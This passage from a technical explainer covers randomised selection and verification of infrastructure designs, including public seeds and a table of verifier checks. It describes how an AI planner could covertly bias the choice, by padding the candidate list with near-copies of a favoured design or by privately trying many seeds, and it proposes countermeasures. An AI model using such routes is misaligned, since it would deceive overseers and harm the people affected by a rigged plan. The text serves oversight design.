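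The planner itself may bias the choice. An AI planner that can choose freely among 1,024 acceptable designs has the equivalent of ten yes-or-no decisions, even if every design passes the same checks, and it could use them to favor a supplier or a region. A random draw outside the planner's control takes those decisions away, under two conditions.

- **The planner must not control the candidate set.** If someone adds 50 near-copies of one design to a list of 100, the chance of drawing that design or a copy rises from 1% to 34%. An AI planner that writes the whole list could make every entry a version of the design it wants. Independent teams could each submit one candidate, or the planner's overseers could group similar designs and draw a group first.
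- **The planner must not control the random seed.** Someone who privately tries 100 seeds has a 63% chance of finding one that selects a particular design from a list of 100.

A lottery also weakens accountability. A landowner who asks why a power line will cross one valley and not another deserves a reason, and the planner can only answer that both routes were acceptable and this one was drawn at random. Without a record, an auditor can't repeat the draw or tell whether it was rigged. Two offices that follow the same procedure may also publish different plans.

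A public seed makes a random choice reproducible. The planner publishes a numbered list of candidates and the selection code, then names a future public random number, such as the result of a particular state lottery. Once the number is out, anyone can run the code and get the same design. The list must be final before the number is drawn, or someone could reorder it to put a favorite in the winning position. A finite list is also easier to audit than a random walk through a continuous set, where small differences in rounding between computers can change the result.

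The seed proves that the planner followed the rule, but it doesn't prove that the list was fair or give the landowner a better reason for the route.

### Checking the chosen design

A verifier can work with any of these methods, but each leaves a different assumption unchecked.

| Method | What the verifier can check | What the check assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage | The design has the lowest adjusted cost | The prior mean and error sizes are right |
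| Finalists | The design is the cheapest finalist and meets the requirements in the finer model | The finer model is right |
| Second objective | Cost is within the slack, and no such design does better on the second objective | The objective measures what people want |
| Average design | The average meets every requirement | The candidates don't share a flaw |
| Robust optimization | The design meets the requirements throughout the uncertainty set | The truth lies in the set |
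| Random draw | Every candidate meets the requirements, and the seed selects this design | The candidate list is fair |

When a linear program uses a second objective to choose among near-ties, the verifier needs two proofs, one for the minimum cost and one for the best value of the second objective. Averaging designs is easier to check, because if they all meet a linear requirement, their average does too. With nonlinear requirements or on-or-off decisions, the verifier has to check the average separately.

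Robust designs can be much harder to verify. If demand in each of 20 regions may be high or low, there are about a million combinations. In a linear model, checking these extremes is enough, since a system that can serve all of them can also serve anything in between.

When a planner chooses at random, checking every candidate design before the draw stops anyone from using a technical objection to throw out a result they dislike. Rejecting failed designs and drawing again gives the same probabilities as drawing only from designs that pass, so either way, each passing design is more likely to be chosen than in the original draw. If half the draws from a 10% quantilizer fail, a passing design can be up to 20 times as likely as in the base distribution, instead of 10.
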